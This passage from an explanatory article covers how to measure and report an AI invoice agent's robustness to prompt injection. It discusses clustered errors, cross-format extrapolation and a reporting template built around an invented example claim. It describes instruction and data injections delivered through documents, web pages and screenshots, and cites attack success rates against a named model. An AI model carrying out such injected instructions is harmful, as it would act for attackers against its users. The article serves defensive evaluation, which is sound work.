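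Even that may be too narrow, because ten objectives is a small number to generalise from, however many attacks the company makes with each. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors understated the uncertainty in small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right error rate at every size they tried.

The adjustment can also be large. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, but on another it was only 10% larger. He recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions, so the company would report "200 attacks, ten objectives".

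Repeating an attack reduces the noise in its result, but it doesn't add an independent case either, so it can't show how well other attacks would work. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Running every question a second time reduces the variance of the average by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs of each attack, the company would learn more by writing new ones.

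If the company used the same 200 attacks in PDFs and screenshots, it could calculate the difference between formats for each attack and put an interval around the average difference. This interval is usually narrower than one from two separate sets of attacks, because an attack that is difficult in one format is often difficult in the other. The company would still need to cluster the differences by objective.

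### From five formats to a sixth

The company may also want to make a claim about formats it didn't test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Similarly, the mean of 5.4% describes only the five formats tested, and the average for all the formats an agent might meet is much harder to know.

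A simple model has an average across formats and a spread between them. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues use for clusters of questions, each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate θ:

rate for one format ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

successes in that format ~ Binomial(number of attacks, rate for that format)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". A large d means the formats have similar rates, and a small d means they differ widely. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies the same kind of model to variations in a system's set-up, such as different prompt templates, when there is only enough money for a few runs of each.

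A rough version is possible by hand with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretch out the differences between small rates and keep the model's predicted rates between 0% and 100%.

1. Convert the five rates. The log-odds are −4.60 for JSON and email, −3.89 for web pages, −3.48 for PDFs and −1.39 for screenshots.
2. Calculate their mean, −3.59, and their standard deviation, 1.32. The mean corresponds to an ASR of about 2.7%.
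3. For a sixth format, the 95% range is the mean ± t × 1.32 × √(1 + 1/5). With five formats, t is 2.78, so the range is −3.59 ± 4.02.
4. Convert the ends back into rates, which gives 0.05% and 61%.

So the five results are compatible with almost any success rate for a sixth format. The calculation treats the five measured rates as exact, so running 20,000 attacks per format instead of 200 would not narrow the range if the rates stayed the same. Testing more formats would narrow it somewhat. With 20 formats and the same mean and spread, the range would be about 0.2% to 32%, still wide because the formats really do differ.

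The statistical model also assumes that the new format is a random draw from the same population as the old ones. If the company had left out screenshots and used the other four formats to predict the next one, the same steps would have given a range of 0.2% to 10%, but the actual result for screenshots was 20%. Those four formats all reach the language model as text, so their results contain no information about how much images differ from text. Knowing how the sixth format is represented is therefore more useful than the formula. If it is another JSON record with similar fields, the existing JSON result is a better guide than the average of all five.

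### A template for the claim

A claim about robustness should contain enough detail for someone else to tell whether it applies to their agent.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the test date |
| Input paths | Each format, the software that converted it and the representation that reached the model |
| Attack classes | Instruction injection, data injection or both, with the objectives and the criterion for success |
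| Attacker budget | Attempts per case, what feedback the attacker received and whether it could revise the payload |
| Safeguards | Which filters, permission checks and human approvals were on |
| Worst format | Its ASR, with the counts, the number of clusters and an interval, beside the rates for the other formats |
| Utility | Benign utility in each format, with the same safeguards on |
| Not tested | Formats, attack classes, languages and budgets that the test left out |

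The agent with four defences in *DefenseComposer* completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks, but it would look safe against fixed attacks if the utility figures were left out. The choice of attack objective can matter just as much. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, attackers with up to 64 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.6% of cases that required only a false answer and 7.9% of those that required a change to an application's data. Reporting only one of these rates could make the model look very weak or fairly strong.

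Suppose the company drops the screenshots, takes the 1.75% average and announces:

> Our invoice agent blocks more than 98% of prompt injections in all major document formats.

With the template, and some invented details to complete it, the claim becomes:

> We tested our invoice agent in November 2026 on model version M-3.1, with a filter for injected instructions switched on and no human approval of payments. The agent received accounting records and emails as JSON, web pages as accessibility trees, PDFs as extracted text, and screenshots as images. We made 200 attacks in each format, half instruction injections and half data injections, covering ten objectives. We tried each fixed payload once, and counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's action with the correct details. Screenshots were the weakest format, with 40 of 200 attacks succeeding (20%, with a 95%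 interval of roughly 9% to 38% after clustering by objective), including 31 of 100 data injections. The rates in the other formats were 1% for records and emails, 2% for web pages and 3% for PDFs. Without an attack, the agent completed 94% of its tasks from records, 91% from emails, 88% from web pages, 90% from PDFs and 81% from screenshots. We did not test repeated or adaptive attacks, scanned PDFs, spreadsheets, audio, or payloads in languages other than English.

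A customer whose agent never takes screenshots can now use the lower rates, and one whose suppliers send scans can see that the test didn't cover scans. If the company updates the model, or if its PDF software starts sending page images along with the text, it needs to retest the affected input paths before citing the rates again.
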